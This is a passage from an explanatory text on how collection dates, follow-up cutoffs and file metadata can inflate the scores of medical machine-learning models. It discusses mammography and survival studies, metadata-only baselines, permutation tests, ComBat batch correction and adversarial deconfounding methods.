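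Researchers still use the rule. *Multimodal Survival Modeling and Fairness-Aware Clinical Machine Learning* (2026) predicts five-year survival in breast cancer. Its test excludes patients whose follow-up stopped before 60 months, but keeps those who died within 60 months. The rule would inflate its scores only if the clinical and genetic inputs also revealed when each patient entered the data.

Follow-up length is an even stronger cue than the date. *Discrete-Time Survival Analysis for Heart Failure Mortality Prediction* (Rane, Choudhari and colleagues, 2026) used records of 299 heart-failure patients to predict death within 180 days. Adding each patient's length of follow-up to the inputs raised the AUC from about 0.73 to nearly 1.00. This is almost inevitable, because follow-up ends by day 180 for patients who died within 180 days and continues past it for confirmed survivors. A scan that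 reveals its date also reveals the longest follow-up the patient could have had, though few researchers would expect an image to contain information about follow-up.

### A simulation with no true signal

In Xu and colleagues' simulation, the inputs contained traces of the date but no information about risk. All 10,000 records had the same event rate of 0.07 per year, which gives about a 30% chance of an event within five years. Some records stopped early at random, and none continued past the cutoff.

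In the first scenario, the cutoff applied equally to people with and without an event. In the second, people from recent years who stayed healthy also had less complete records, which is common in hospitals. A pathology report may add a cancer to the records at any time, but a healthy woman's record may end at her last visit, even if she stays well for years afterwards.

The researchers trained three kinds of model. The first is a classifier for fixed horizons. The second, a discrete-time survival model, divides follow-up into intervals and estimates the chance of an event in each. The third, a Cox model, compares each person who had an event with everyone still under observation at that moment.

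| | Equal follow-up: five-year AUC | C-index | Incomplete healthy follow-up: five-year AUC | C-index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Date alone | 0.745 | – | 0.824 | – |
| Classifier | 0.740 | 0.505 | 0.821 | 0.610 |
| Discrete-time survival model | 0.733 | 0.506 | 0.806 | 0.606 |
| Cox model | 0.453 | 0.505 | 0.820 | 0.609 |

The classifier had no real signal to learn, and it did almost exactly as well as the date alone. To check whether a model's scores follow the date, Xu and colleagues use the *outcome-conditional date concordance* (OCDC), which measures how often the later of two records with similar outcomes and follow-up gets the higher predicted risk. A value of 0.5 means the scores don't favour later records. The classifier's OCDC was 0.876 in the first scenario.

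The result for the discrete-time survival model is surprising, because such models are supposed to handle censoring correctly. One possible reason is that the intervals are too coarse. If the records end partway through an interval, the model may count events that happened before that point but drop the healthy people, which is the same asymmetry on a smaller scale. Even a slight preference for recent dates could produce an AUC like 0.733, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. The model's lower OCDC of 0.671 fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

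#### Why the C-index escapes in one scenario

Harrell's *C-index* measures how well a model ranks patients by when they have an event, without fixing a horizon. *Review and evaluation of performance measures for survival prediction models* defines a pair of patients as usable if the shorter of their two recorded times ends in an event. The C-index is the share of usable pairs in which the patient with the shorter time had the higher predicted risk. A value of 0.5 again means the model ranks patients no better than chance.

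A model that always gives the later scan the higher risk would rank a woman from the clinic's 2018 group, who has three years of follow-up, above a woman from its 2014 group, who has seven.

| What happens | Usable pair? | Is the model right? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 woman has cancer after 1 year, 2014 woman stays healthy | Yes | Yes |
| 2014 woman has cancer after 1 year, 2018 woman stays healthy | Yes | No |
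| 2014 woman has cancer after 4 years, 2018 woman stays healthy | No | – |

The first two outcomes are equally likely, so the model is right half the time. A five-year AUC would exclude the 2018 woman whenever she stayed healthy. The C-index keeps her as a comparison for the three years the clinic followed her, and doesn't count what happens to the other woman after that.

Now suppose the clinic's records for a healthy 2018 woman stop after six months because she hasn't been back. The pair in the second row becomes unusable, since its shorter time no longer ends in an event. The first row stays usable because a 2018 woman's cancer would still be recorded. This leaves only the pairs that the model gets right, so the C-index rises above 0.5.

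The Cox model is also safe only in the first scenario, where follow-up is equal and the date doesn't help predict which of the people still under observation will have the next event. When follow-up of healthy people is incomplete, those with recent dates leave the comparison too early, which makes recent dates look riskier in the data.

### The same mammograms with five more years of follow-up

Xu and colleagues then tested a real collection of 25,511 mammography exams from 8,702 women, taken between January 2013 and August 2020. They split the data by woman, with 70% for training and 30% for testing. They identified cancers from pathology records and used later screening visits to confirm that the other women were still free of cancer. Follow-up was incomplete in the same way as in the second scenario, because the original records stopped in August 2020. The median documented follow-up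 was 4.5 years for earlier exams but only 1.3 years for later ones.

The researchers later extended the outcome records to August 2025, which gave them two versions of the dataset with the same images but different amounts of follow-up. They trained a network with the same design and settings on each version. Neither network received the dates, but a separate network could predict the year of an exam from the image with an AUC of 0.83.

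| Years ahead | Too recent, original records | Date alone, original | Model, original | Date alone, extended | Model, extended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 39% | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 56% | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 73% | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 86% | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.68 |

With the original records, the model seemed to get better the further ahead it predicted. That is suspicious, since the distant future is usually harder to predict. With the extended records, its AUC was about 0.68 at every horizon.

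A five-year AUC of 0.86 would also have been remarkable for this task. Arasu, Habel and colleagues (2023) found AUCs of 0.63 to 0.67 for several mammography algorithms in *Comparison of Mammography AI Algorithms with a Clinical Risk Model*. Their exams were all from 2016, which leaves little room for this kind of leakage, and they followed the women until 2021. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports AUCs of 0.65 to 0.71 for Mirai, a well-known risk model, in real-world cohorts. The 0.68 is in line with these results, which makes it much easier to believe than 0.86.

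The extended records add cancers diagnosed several years after the exam, which should be harder to predict, but this probably explains little of the drop. In the original records, doctors diagnosed all the cancers from recent exams soon afterwards, and some may already have been visible in the image. If this difference mattered much, the model trained on the extended records should have done better at two years than at five, but it scored 0.68 at both.

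The OCDC fell from 0.56–0.58 to 0.49, so the first model favoured later exams and the second did not. The first model's OCDC looks low next to the simulation's 0.876. It may understate the problem, because healthy women's length of follow-up depends heavily on the exam date, so matching them on follow-up leaves mostly pairs from similar dates. The first model had probably also learned some real signs of risk, as the second did.

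The C-index of the date alone fell from 0.71 to 0.50 with longer follow-up, but the model's fell only from 0.70 to 0.67. Someone who reported only the C-index would have seen a much smaller problem than someone who reported the five-year AUC.

The experiment used only one collection. The researchers also changed the follow-up in the training and test data together, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the inflation came from what the first model had learned and how much from how it was tested. It is still strong evidence that the 0.86 depended on the cutoff, because both versions used the same images.

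### Reweighting, restricting or waiting

Xu and colleagues used the discrete-time survival model to compare three remedies in the simulation. The last column comes from their control for event drift, in which the risk actually rose over time.

| Five-year AUC | Equal follow-up | Incomplete healthy follow-up | Risk really rises |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No remedy | 0.733 | 0.806 | 0.814 |
| Reweighting | 0.704 | 0.779 | 0.787 |
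| Restricting the cohort | 0.500 | 0.630 | 0.532 |
| Longer follow-up | 0.497 | 0.513 | 0.581 |

Reweighting is the standard statistical correction for censoring. It gives more weight to people whose outcome the study observed, so that they stand in for similar people whose records stopped early. If half of a group dropped out, each person who stayed counts twice. But in the clinic example, nobody from 2018 has five years of healthy follow-up, so there is no one to count twice. Kvamme and Borgan show mathematically that the weights are valid only if everyone has some chance of remaining under observation up to the horizon. In one of their simulations, the weighted score gave a better rating to a classifier that had learned the cutoff than to the true survival probabilities.

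Another weakness of the usual weights is that, according to Blanche and colleagues, they assume censoring is unrelated to the score being tested. That assumption fails if the score varies with the date.

**Restricting the cohort** means keeping only records with *D* ≤ *τ* − *n*, whether or not the person had an event. In the clinic example, this removes the 100 cases from 2017 onwards, and the date-only AUC returns to 0.50. Kvamme and Borgan propose a measure of prediction error that similarly leaves out everyone whose available follow-up is shorter than the horizon. Restriction worked completely in the first scenario but only partly in the second, because a healthy person can have five years of *available* follow-up but fewer years on record. It can also discard many records, and at a five-year horizon it would have removed about 86% of the exams from the original mammography data.

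Keeping the recent women and labeling them healthy unless they have become cases reverses the leak when the end date is fixed. Reps and colleagues recommend including patients who were lost to follow-up, and this worked fairly well in their data. But in the clinic example, the date-only AUC would become 0.38, because recent women have had less time to become cases. A model could then reach 0.62 by treating older scans as riskier.

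Longer follow-up removed nearly all the inflation in both scenarios. If the clinic's records ran until 1 January 2025, every group would contribute 50 cases and 950 controls. Xu and colleagues recommend at least *n* years of available follow-up after the latest scan. Researchers who can't wait that long can choose a shorter horizon.

Without a remedy, the event-drift control had almost the same AUC as the second scenario (0.814 against 0.806). The OCDC didn't distinguish them either, because it was also high when the risk really rose. Only longer follow-up did, lowering the AUC to 0.581 where the risk had changed and 0.513 where it hadn't. Restriction preserved less of the real effect, perhaps because it also removed the later records, in which the risk was highest.

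In the extended mammography data, the date alone still had an AUC of 0.55 at five years. This might reflect a small real change in risk, but some of it could come from the cutoff, since Xu and colleagues report that 7% of the exams still lacked enough follow-up for a five-year test.

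## How can one test whether a score rests on the era?

Some checks for an era confound take minutes and use only the files at hand, so it makes sense to run those before collecting new data.

### A baseline that never sees the content

A *metadata-only baseline* is a classifier that receives facts such as the date, file size or record number, but none of the content. Ranking the breast thermography images by year was one such baseline, and the file-only classifier on children's X-rays was another. If such a baseline scores about as well as the real model, the model's score alone can't show whether it learned anything about the disease.

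The simplest test is to rank the examples by date, but this only detects associations that run in one direction. Suppose a clinic photographed half of its sick people in 2012, all of its healthy people in 2015 and the other half of its sick people in 2018. Ranking by year gives an AUC of 0.5, even though every diagnosis can be inferred from the year. A small classifier trained on the year would learn this pattern, so it is the safer choice.

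### An audit of six mammography datasets

In *Label leakage through file headers*, Toufah, Saad and El Hafidi (2026) ran metadata-only baselines and similar checks on six public mammography datasets. While preparing to compare quantum and ordinary machine-learning models, they found that image size revealed the label in one dataset. Without that check, they would have expected every model in the comparison to score close to 1.0.

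They call each check a *control*, and used four main kinds of input:

- the image's dimensions (width, height, megapixels and aspect ratio), which they read from the file header
- four measures of texture, such as sharpness and contrast, which they took after resizing every image to the same size
- the part of the dataset that the image belongs to
- the serial number in the patient's identifier

None of these controls should reveal a diagnosis, so each should score about 0.5. The researchers also tested age alone, but only for context, because age can be associated with cancer in the patients themselves.

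Toufah and colleagues ran every control with the same classifier, a standard method that combines many small decision trees. They kept its default settings so that nobody could object that they had tuned it to fail a dataset. If a control reached an AUC of 0.60, training had to stop until someone investigated. They describe this threshold as a screening rule, not a statistical test. It leaves some room for chance, since the controls that scored near 0.5 had a standard deviation of at most 0.022 across 20 repeated splits.

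| Dataset | Input | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KAU-BCMD, researchers' copy | Dimensions | 1.0000 |
| KAU-BCMD, public archive | Dimensions | 0.979 |
| CMMD, both parts | Dimensions | 0.500 |
| | Texture | 0.628 |
| | Part of the dataset | 0.7753 |
| CMMD, first part only | Dimensions | 0.500 |
| | Texture | 0.581 |
| | Record number | 0.9926 |
| CBIS-DDSM | Dimensions | 0.654 |
| | Record number | 0.540 |
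| VinDr-Mammo, 60% of the images | Dimensions | 0.573 |
| INbreast | Dimensions | 0.486 |
| M-SYNTH, simulated images | Whole-image features | 0.507 |

#### Image size in KAU-BCMD

KAU-BCMD comes from King Abdulaziz University in Saudi Arabia. Its labels are radiologists' ratings, and the task was to separate images rated negative from those rated suspicious. In the researchers' copy, 1,552 of the 1,865 negative images measured 2816 × 3584 pixels, while 98 of the 126 suspicious ones measured 467 × 578. No suspicious image had the same dimensions as any negative one, so the dimensions alone were enough for a perfect score.

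The public archive scored slightly lower because of one patient. All four suspicious images that are 1,282 pixels wide are hers, and this width lies between a common suspicious width (1,267) and a negative one (1,284). Whenever she is in the test set, the training set has no images of that width, and the classifier ranks hers with the negative ones. Looking up the exact dimensions would still separate the classes perfectly.

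Giving every image the same dimensions seems an obvious remedy. The researchers tried it in two ways, and also tried keeping only the small images:

| Remedy | Input | Researchers' copy | Public archive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Resize to 224 × 224 | Texture | 0.863 | 0.847 |
| Scale the short side to 467 pixels, then resize | Texture | 0.930 | 0.853 |
| Keep only images under 0.5 megapixels | Dimensions and texture | 1.000 | 0.980 |

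The third remedy failed in the researchers' copy because the two classes still differed in image size, with the remaining negative images at 0.48 megapixels and the suspicious ones at 0.27. Toufah and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that resizing can't give the two classes a common history because traces such as compression marks survive in one of them.

Separate export or cropping procedures for the two classes would explain the pattern, but the researchers didn't see how anyone produced the files. The pattern may therefore be unrelated to when the hospital took the images.

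#### Record order in CMMD

All CMMD images have the same dimensions, so the control based on dimensions scored exactly 0.5. Texture failed, so the researchers compared the dataset's two parts. In the first part, 50.9% of 1,107 breasts have a malignant diagnosis, compared with 98.4% of 765 in the second. The second part holds 57.2% of all the malignant breasts and 2.2% of the benign ones, so the formula from the clinic example gives a score of ½ + ½ (0.572 − 0.022) = 0.775 from knowing only which part a breast is in.

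The researchers then kept only the first part, which passed the checks on dimensions and texture. Later they added the record number as a control, and it predicted the diagnosis almost perfectly. The diagnoses come in long runs. When the records are sorted by number and split into ten equal groups, the fifth, sixth and seventh groups contain no malignant cases, and the ninth is almost entirely malignant. A simple ranking by record number would have looked much less alarming, since the shares of malignant cases in these groups imply an AUC of only about 0.64.

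A network that receives only pixels could benefit from the record number only if something in the images changed along with it, for instance because the hospital numbered patients by date and replaced its equipment over time. Toufah and colleagues didn't test whether any image property follows record order. If somebody merely sorted the records by diagnosis before numbering them, the AUC of 0.9926 has no bearing on what a network can learn from the images.

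#### Choices made after seeing results

The researchers fixed the threshold and the controls for dimensions and texture in a dated internal document before they tested CMMD. They made several other choices later, and say so:

- They checked their copy of KAU-BCMD before they had written any protocol.
- They added the part of the dataset as a stopping control after texture had failed on CMMD.
- They added the record number after the first part of CMMD had passed.
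- They decided to apply the threshold to the mean of 20 splits, instead of to a single split, after seeing the results.

The last choice matters for CBIS-DDSM, which contains scanned films of two kinds of abnormality. On the official splits for these two kinds, the dimensions scored 0.588 and 0.563, both below the threshold. Image size is also a less clear-cut control here, because the films are cropped to the breast and their size may partly reflect the breast itself.

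KAU-BCMD and the full CMMD fail at any threshold from 0.55 to 0.75, so their failure doesn't depend on the choice of 0.60. The researchers work for a company that develops mammography software, and two of them have applied for a patent on checking inputs. But anyone can check the main findings, because the image sizes and record numbers are public.

### Why a strong baseline isn't proof

A strong baseline shows that a model could have scored well without learning to recognize the disease, but it may have learned to anyway. Toufah and colleagues didn't measure how much any of these cues would raise a diagnostic model's score.

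In the brain-tumour benchmark, eight pretrained networks separated tumour from no tumour with a balanced accuracy of 0.965 to 0.989, little better than the 0.959 from file properties alone. But the networks received only pixels resized to a fixed grid, not the file properties, so Vangala and colleagues call this parity of information, not of mechanism. The networks could have used either traces of the source in the pixels or the tumours themselves. On the harder task of distinguishing three kinds of tumour and no tumour, file properties scored only 0.652, while the best network scored 0.950. That network must have used more than those file properties, although part of the gap could come from brightness or other traces of the source.

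Language researchers faced the same question earlier in natural language inference, where a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In 2018, researchers found that models could often predict the answer from the second sentence alone, because the people who wrote these sentences had left patterns in them. This raised doubts about whether models given both sentences used the first. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested this in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. A model given only the second sentence was 70% accurate, and one given both was 91% accurate.

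They then chose examples that a simple model had got right, and rewrote the context so that the correct answer changed while the target sentence stayed the same. A model that ignored the context would keep giving the old answer. They made 600 such edits, half of them in a closely related task. For seven of the eight types of edit, the full model was right 75–90% of the time. For the eighth, which changed a neutral pair into one where the second sentence follows from the first, it was right 42% of the time.

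Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that partial-input baselines are "agnostic warning signs", but their result doesn't show that every full-input model avoids the patterns these baselines use. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covered more tasks and datasets and found that some full-input models do rely on such patterns, depending on the task and the data.

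A weak baseline doesn't rule out a confound, because a control can detect only the cues its designers gave it. The first part of CMMD passed two controls before it failed a third.

### Predicting the era from the content

The next test is to train a classifier to predict the era from the images alone. This measures *recoverability*, the first of the three conditions for an inflated score. Recoverability is often high in medical images. Konz and Mazurowski (2023), in *Reverse Engineering Breast MRIs*, trained a network that could identify the scanner model, magnet strength and many other settings from the scan alone.

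This test can mislead if the era and the disease are already linked. A classifier that distinguishes 2012 from 2018 in the clinic's photographs might rely on swollen joints, because nearly everyone with swollen joints came in 2018. It would then seem to detect the era when it had detected the disease. Jöchl and Uhl found the same problem in networks that date photographs. The evaluator should therefore train and test the era classifier on healthy people only, or on sick people only. This is possible only if at least one of the two groups spans more than one era.

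It is mildly reassuring if a classifier fails to predict the era, though a better one might succeed. If a classifier succeeds, the diagnostic model could have used the era, but we still don't know whether it did.

### A recoverable era may go unused

In *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022) studied this problem with patients' age instead of the era. They trained networks to detect disease in chest X-rays, then used *probes*, simple classifiers trained on the networks' internal activations, to predict age. The probes did better than chance, although nobody had trained the networks to recognise age.

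To test whether this information affected the diagnoses, the researchers trained many versions of each network, rewarding some for encoding age and penalising others. They then checked whether the versions that encoded age more strongly also performed more unevenly across age groups. They clearly did when sick people in the training data were about 11 years older than healthy ones, but not when the ages were balanced. A probe could not have revealed this difference, because it appeared even among networks that encoded age about equally well. Their performance differed by an average of 47% per decade of life after training on the unbalanced data, and by 1.6% after training on the balanced data.

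A skin-disease model performed worse on acne in older patients, but probably not because it used age as a shortcut. The model encoded age strongly, and patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, which suggests a shortcut. However, changing how strongly the model encoded age had no statistically significant effect on the uneven performance.

The same approach could test whether a score rests on the era. Researchers would vary how strongly a network encodes the date and measure its score on data in which date and disease are unrelated. But this requires training many networks (Brown and colleagues trained 125 for a single chest X-ray experiment), so an outside evaluator with access to one finished model can't do it.

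Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, also measured recoverability and use separately. They trained networks on three sets of 6.4 million captioned photographs in which camera settings had a weak, medium or strong association with the subject of the picture. The settings interfered most with the networks' recognition of the subject when the association was strongest. How well a probe could predict the settings showed no such clear pattern. An evaluator using only a probe could therefore have missed the change in how much the networks used the settings.

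Another method compares which parts of an image different models rely on. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) ranks image regions by their importance to the model under test, to a model trained on balanced data, and to a model that predicts the suspected cue. If the first ranking resembles the third in ways that the second doesn't, the model under test may be using the cue. The evidence is only correlational. The method also needs enough balanced data to train the second model, and a dataset with a strong era confound may not have it.

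### Comparing people from the same era

If all the sick and healthy people in a comparison were photographed with the same camera, the tint of the pictures can't help a model rank them. A high AUC within one era is therefore good evidence that the model can use something other than the era. But it is hard to find enough people from the same era to compare.

In the thermography test set, only 31 of the 696 pairs of a normal and a sick image come from the same year. Rather than use only these pairs, Wanniarachchi Kankanamge and colleagues combined the 14 normal and 7 sick images from 2013 and 2014, but the year still predicts the diagnosis in that group.

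It would have been a weak test in any case. If a model ranks people at random, every order is equally likely, and the standard error of its AUC is

√[(*s* + *h* + 1) / (12 × *s* × *h*)],

where *s* is the number of sick people and *h* the number of healthy ones. With 7 and 14, this is √(22/1176), or about 0.14. A model that only guesses would then score anywhere between about 0.23 and 0.77 in 95% of such tests. A model with a true AUC of 0.70 would exceed 0.77 only about 30% of the time, so the test would usually fail to distinguish it from guessing.

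Using only the 31 pairs from the same year raises the standard error to about 0.20 and widens the range of scores expected from guessing to 0.11–0.89. A low score on so few pairs is very weak evidence that a model relied on the era. An evaluator would need about 67 sick and 67 healthy people from one era to reduce the standard error to 0.05.

A year may also be too long. If a hospital changed its camera in June and recruited most of its patients afterwards, a comparison within that year would still be confounded. Shorter periods reduce this risk but leave even fewer pairs.

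### Scores and dates within one class

Another test can use people from years that contain only one class. The evaluator checks whether sick people from later dates get higher scores than those from earlier dates, then does the same for healthy people.

A test of whether a score rests on the era should examine each class separately. If most sick people were imaged late in the collection period, a model that recognises only the disease will also give higher scores to later images, because more of them show sick people. The thermography study's correlations between score and year have this problem because they combine the classes. The researchers could check directly by calculating the correlation separately for normal and sick images.

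Spisak (2022), in *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models*, turned this idea into a formal test. It asks whether a model's scores are related to a suspected confound beyond what the true label explains. With two classes, a simple version works as follows:

1. Measure how strongly the scores are related to the dates.
2. Shuffle the dates among the sick people, and separately among the healthy people. This keeps the link between date and disease but breaks any other link between date and score.
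3. Measure the relationship again, and repeat the shuffling many times.
4. Count how often the shuffled dates are related to the scores at least as strongly as the real ones. That share is the P value.

Spisak's own version also works for labels that are numbers instead of classes. In his simulations, partial Spearman correlation, a more familiar method, gave too many false positives when the data were skewed or the relationships curved. His test avoided this except when the data were extremely skewed.

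Even with only 50 people, the test nearly always detected a confound that explained more than 25% of the variation in the scores. With 1,000 people, its detection rate was at least 94% for a confound that explained about 4% of the variation.

Spisak applied such a test to a model that predicted reasoning test scores from brain scans of 999 healthy volunteers in the Human Connectome Project, a large US study. The collection period explained 3.2% of the variation in the actual scores but 7.1% of the variation in the predictions. Later volunteers tended to get higher predictions, and the P value was below 0.0001. The predictions therefore followed the collection period more closely than the actual scores could explain.

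A positive result does not by itself show that the score rests on the era. If the sick people who came later had more advanced disease, a sound model might also give them higher scores. The date concordance in the mammography follow-up study had a similar weakness, since it was also high when the risk really rose.

**The test can also miss the most extreme confounds.** In the original clinic example, the clinic photographed every healthy person with the old camera and every sick person with the new one. The tint doesn't vary within a class, so a model that relies only on tint produces no correlation for the test to detect. The thermography data come close to this, since only three of the 53 images break the 2014 date rule.

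### New data with era and label unrelated

When the era and the diagnosis coincide this closely, no analysis of the existing scores can separate them. The evaluator needs new data in which healthy and sick people have the same mix of dates and equipment. Wanniarachchi Kankanamge and colleagues say that the released thermography data don't allow this.

The clinic could recruit both groups in the same weeks, photograph them in random order with one camera, and run the model on the new pictures without retraining it. If the AUC stays near its old level, the model can score that well without the era. If the AUC falls to 0.5, the model can't recognise the disease in the new pictures, whatever it used before.

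Stojnić and colleagues showed that comparing results across test sets can reveal a shortcut. They gave each kind of object in a large photo collection its own JPEG compression setting and varied how often the training images followed this rule. As the link grew stronger, the networks became more accurate on test images that followed the rule, but strong links made them less accurate on the original test images, which didn't follow it.

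As with a temporal split, a fall in the score may come from differences between the old and new patients. If the old camera still works, the clinic can avoid this by photographing each person's hand with both cameras. The disease is then the same in both pictures, so any consistent difference between the two scores must come from the camera or the way the staff used it. DeGrave and colleagues used the same logic when they swapped the letters on chest X-rays. This test covers only the cues that someone deliberately changes, so a model might still respond to another habit of the period, such as how people held their hands.

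## Can the confound be removed after collection?

Researchers can sometimes remove an era confound after collection, but only if at least one era contains both healthy and sick people or they have relevant information from outside the collection. Otherwise, they can't separate the effect of the disease from the effect of the era.

### Two explanations for the same pictures

In the original clinic example, the staff photographed 100 healthy people with the old camera and 100 sick people with the new one. Suppose a program measures how red each hand looks, and gets these averages:

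| | Old camera | New camera |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Healthy | 10 (100 people) | nobody |
| Sick | nobody | 15 (100 people) |

The disease may add all 5 points of redness, the camera may add all 5, or the disease may add 2 and the camera 3. Each of these fits the table perfectly, however many people the staff photograph on this schedule. Likewise, the photographs don't determine whether a neural network should rely on the joints or the tint, so its choice depends on its built-in biases. A doctor may know that the disease reddens the joints, but that knowledge doesn't come from these photographs.

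Now suppose the disease really adds 2 and the camera 3, and the staff photographed a few people of each kind with the other camera:

| | Old camera | New camera |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Healthy | 10 (90 people) | 13 (10 people) |
| Sick | 12 (10 people) | 15 (90 people) |

Comparing people on the same camera now gives the right answer of 2. *Methods that remove batch effects while retaining group differences* (Nygaard, Rødland and Hovig, 2015) gives a formula for the precision of this answer. The standard error of the disease effect is *σ*/√*ν*, where *σ* is the spread of redness among people with the same diagnosis and camera, and *ν* is the sum of 1/(1/*h* + 1/*s*) over all eras, with *h* healthy and *s* sick people in each era. This assumes the disease adds the same amount of redness in both eras.

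| Healthy and sick, old camera | Healthy and sick, new camera | *ν* | Standard error | Equally precise balanced study |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 and 0 | 0 and 100 | 0 | no estimate possible | none |
| 99 and 1 | 1 and 99 | 1.98 | 0.71*σ* | 8 people |
| 95 and 5 | 5 and 95 | 9.5 | 0.32*σ* | 38 people |
| 90 and 10 | 10 and 90 | 18 | 0.24*σ* | 72 people |
| 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 | 50 | 0.14*σ* | 200 people |

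If each era contains one exception, the effect can be estimated, but the estimate is nearly useless. If *σ* is 4, its standard error is 2.8, which is larger than the effect.

Filling one empty cell is enough to get an estimate. If the staff add pictures of 10 healthy people taken with the new camera to the original 200, *ν* is 9.1 and the standard error is 0.33*σ*. The estimate then comes entirely from the new camera's pictures, so the 100 old pictures of healthy people contribute nothing to it.

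#### Borrowing information from another task

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020) appear to get around this limit in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*. They selected training X-rays so that heart failure coincided exactly with an attribute such as being 63 or older, and tested on patients for whom the two were unrelated. With age as the attribute, ordinary training gave an AUC of 0.66.

They then trained a network on two large public X-ray collections, and then on diagnosing pneumonia in patients whose age was unrelated to the diagnosis. Finally, they froze all but its last layer and fitted that layer to the skewed heart-failure data. The AUC rose to 0.84, but with only 111 test patients, both the earlier figure (0.54–0.77) and the new one (0.73–0.92) are imprecise.

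This is consistent with the limit, because the other X-rays supplied information that the skewed data lacked. Pneumonia and heart failure can both put fluid in the lungs, so features that help with one may help with the other. To use this method against an era confound, researchers would need a related diagnosis for which both eras contain healthy and sick people.

### Matching and reweighting

The simplest remedy is to balance the eras equally. In the collection with 90 and 10 people per cell, matching means keeping all 10 people in each small cell and choosing 10 from each large one. The camera then no longer predicts the diagnosis, but only 40 of the 200 people remain.

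Reweighting keeps everyone and counts each person in a small cell nine times. It gives the same precision as a balanced study of 72 people, so it loses less than matching. But a network trained this way is trained repeatedly on the same 20 people from the small cells and may memorise them. As with incomplete follow-up, neither method helps when a cell is empty.

Researchers often need to match on traits such as age as well, because the people in two collections can differ in more than their diagnosis. Bridgeford, Powell and colleagues (2025), in *When no answer is better than a wrong answer*, did this for 27 sets of brain scans. They wanted to know whether two datasets differed because of how the scans were made or because of who was in them. Their method has three steps:

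1. Estimate from each person's age, sex and continent how likely that person would be to appear in each dataset.
2. Drop people who would be very unlikely to appear in one of them.
3. Compare the datasets using only the people who remain. To correct a difference as well as detect it, first pair each person with a similar one from the other dataset.

For 242 of the 351 pairs of datasets, fewer than 30 scans remained, and the researchers drew no conclusion. A more conventional test, which adjusted for the same traits without requiring overlap, almost always found no difference when the overlap was low. A reader could easily have taken that as evidence that the datasets were compatible. In simulations, conventional correction also went wrong when the overlap was low and the true relationship was curved, because it extended a straight line into ages that one dataset didn't cover.

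### Batch correction with ComBat

ComBat is a widely used program for correcting batch effects in tables of measurements, such as gene activity or the thickness of brain regions. It estimates how much each batch shifts and stretches each measurement, then reverses these changes. It stabilises the estimates for small batches by using information from the other measurements.

A simplified version, which only subtracts each era's average, can remove part of the disease effect. In the second redness table, the average is 10.2 for the old camera and 14.8 for the new one. Overall, sick people look 4.4 points redder than healthy people before subtraction and 0.72 points redder after it. The corrected difference is well below the true 2 because each era's average includes part of the disease effect. When era and diagnosis coincide completely, subtraction leaves no difference.

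ComBat can avoid this if the user supplies the diagnoses and sets it to preserve differences between them. It then estimates the camera effect from people with the same diagnosis, and its estimate of the disease effect is correct on average. But Nygaard and colleagues showed that an analyst who treats the corrected data as ordinary data will be overconfident. In the 90-and-10 collection, the standard error should be 0.24*σ*, but the usual calculation gives 0.14*σ* because it ignores the uncertainty in the correction. Collecting more people in the same proportions doesn't fix this.

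Nygaard and colleagues reanalysed an experiment that compared a multiple sclerosis drug with a generic version, in which several batches contained only one of the two. After they adjusted the data with ComBat, 2,011 genes seemed to respond differently to the two drugs. When they instead included the batch in the statistical test, only 11 did. The 2,011 figure does not come from the original study, which had prepared its data differently. They also ran the worked example from the software's manual on random numbers, and again got too many small P values.

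Supplying the diagnoses causes another problem when testing a diagnostic model. A clinic can't use a new patient's diagnosis to correct their picture because it doesn't know the diagnosis yet. If researchers correct the test set using its diagnoses, they leak the answers into the inputs.

A model may still be able to detect the era after a successful correction. Standard ComBat adjusts each measurement separately, so the relationships between measurements can still differ. *Mitigating site effects in covariance for machine learning in neuroimaging data* reports that machine learning could still detect the site of brain scans after standard harmonisation, but that also adjusting these relationships almost entirely prevented this detection. Resizing the mammograms in KAU-BCMD failed similarly, because texture still predicted the label.

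### Training a network to ignore the era

**Adversarial training** changes the network instead of the data. One part of the network, the encoder, turns each picture into a short list of numbers, its *features*. One classifier predicts the disease from these features, and another predicts the era. Training improves both classifiers, but it also changes the encoder to help the disease classifier and hinder the era classifier. If this works, the features can be used to predict the disease but not the era.

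**Feature separation** divides the features into two groups, one for predicting the disease and one for predicting the era. A penalty discourages any statistical dependence between the groups, so that signs of the era stay out of the disease features. Researchers can measure the dependence in several ways:

- *Distance correlation* checks whether pictures that are far apart in one group of features also tend to be far apart in the other.
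- *Mutual information* measures how much one group reveals about the other. A common way to estimate it is to train an extra network to tell real pairs of features, taken from one picture, from pairs shuffled between pictures.
- *Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) compares the overall distributions of the two groups.

Both approaches require the era of each training picture, and both still have the original limit. If everyone photographed with the new camera is sick, any feature that predicts the disease in the training data also predicts the camera, so a network that removed all information about the camera would also remove the information it needs to detect the disease.

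### The Müller and Berens benchmark

Müller and Berens compared these methods on three datasets, each with one known confounder:

- handwritten digits, where the task was to tell 0–4 from 5–9 and the confounder was thin or thick strokes
- chest X-rays, where the task was to detect fluid around the lungs and the confounder was the patient's sex
- retinal scans, where the task was to detect drusen (deposits under the retina) and the confounder was an artificial filter that imitated acquisition noise

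They selected the training images so that the confounder matched the label 95% of the time. In their hardest test, it matched only 5% of the time. By the formula from the clinic example, a model that detected the confounder perfectly and used nothing else would have an AUC of 0.05 on this test. "Rebalancing" in the table means repeating images from the rare combinations of confounder and label.

| AUC on the reversed test | Digits | Chest X-rays | Retinal scans |
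| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Rebalancing | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
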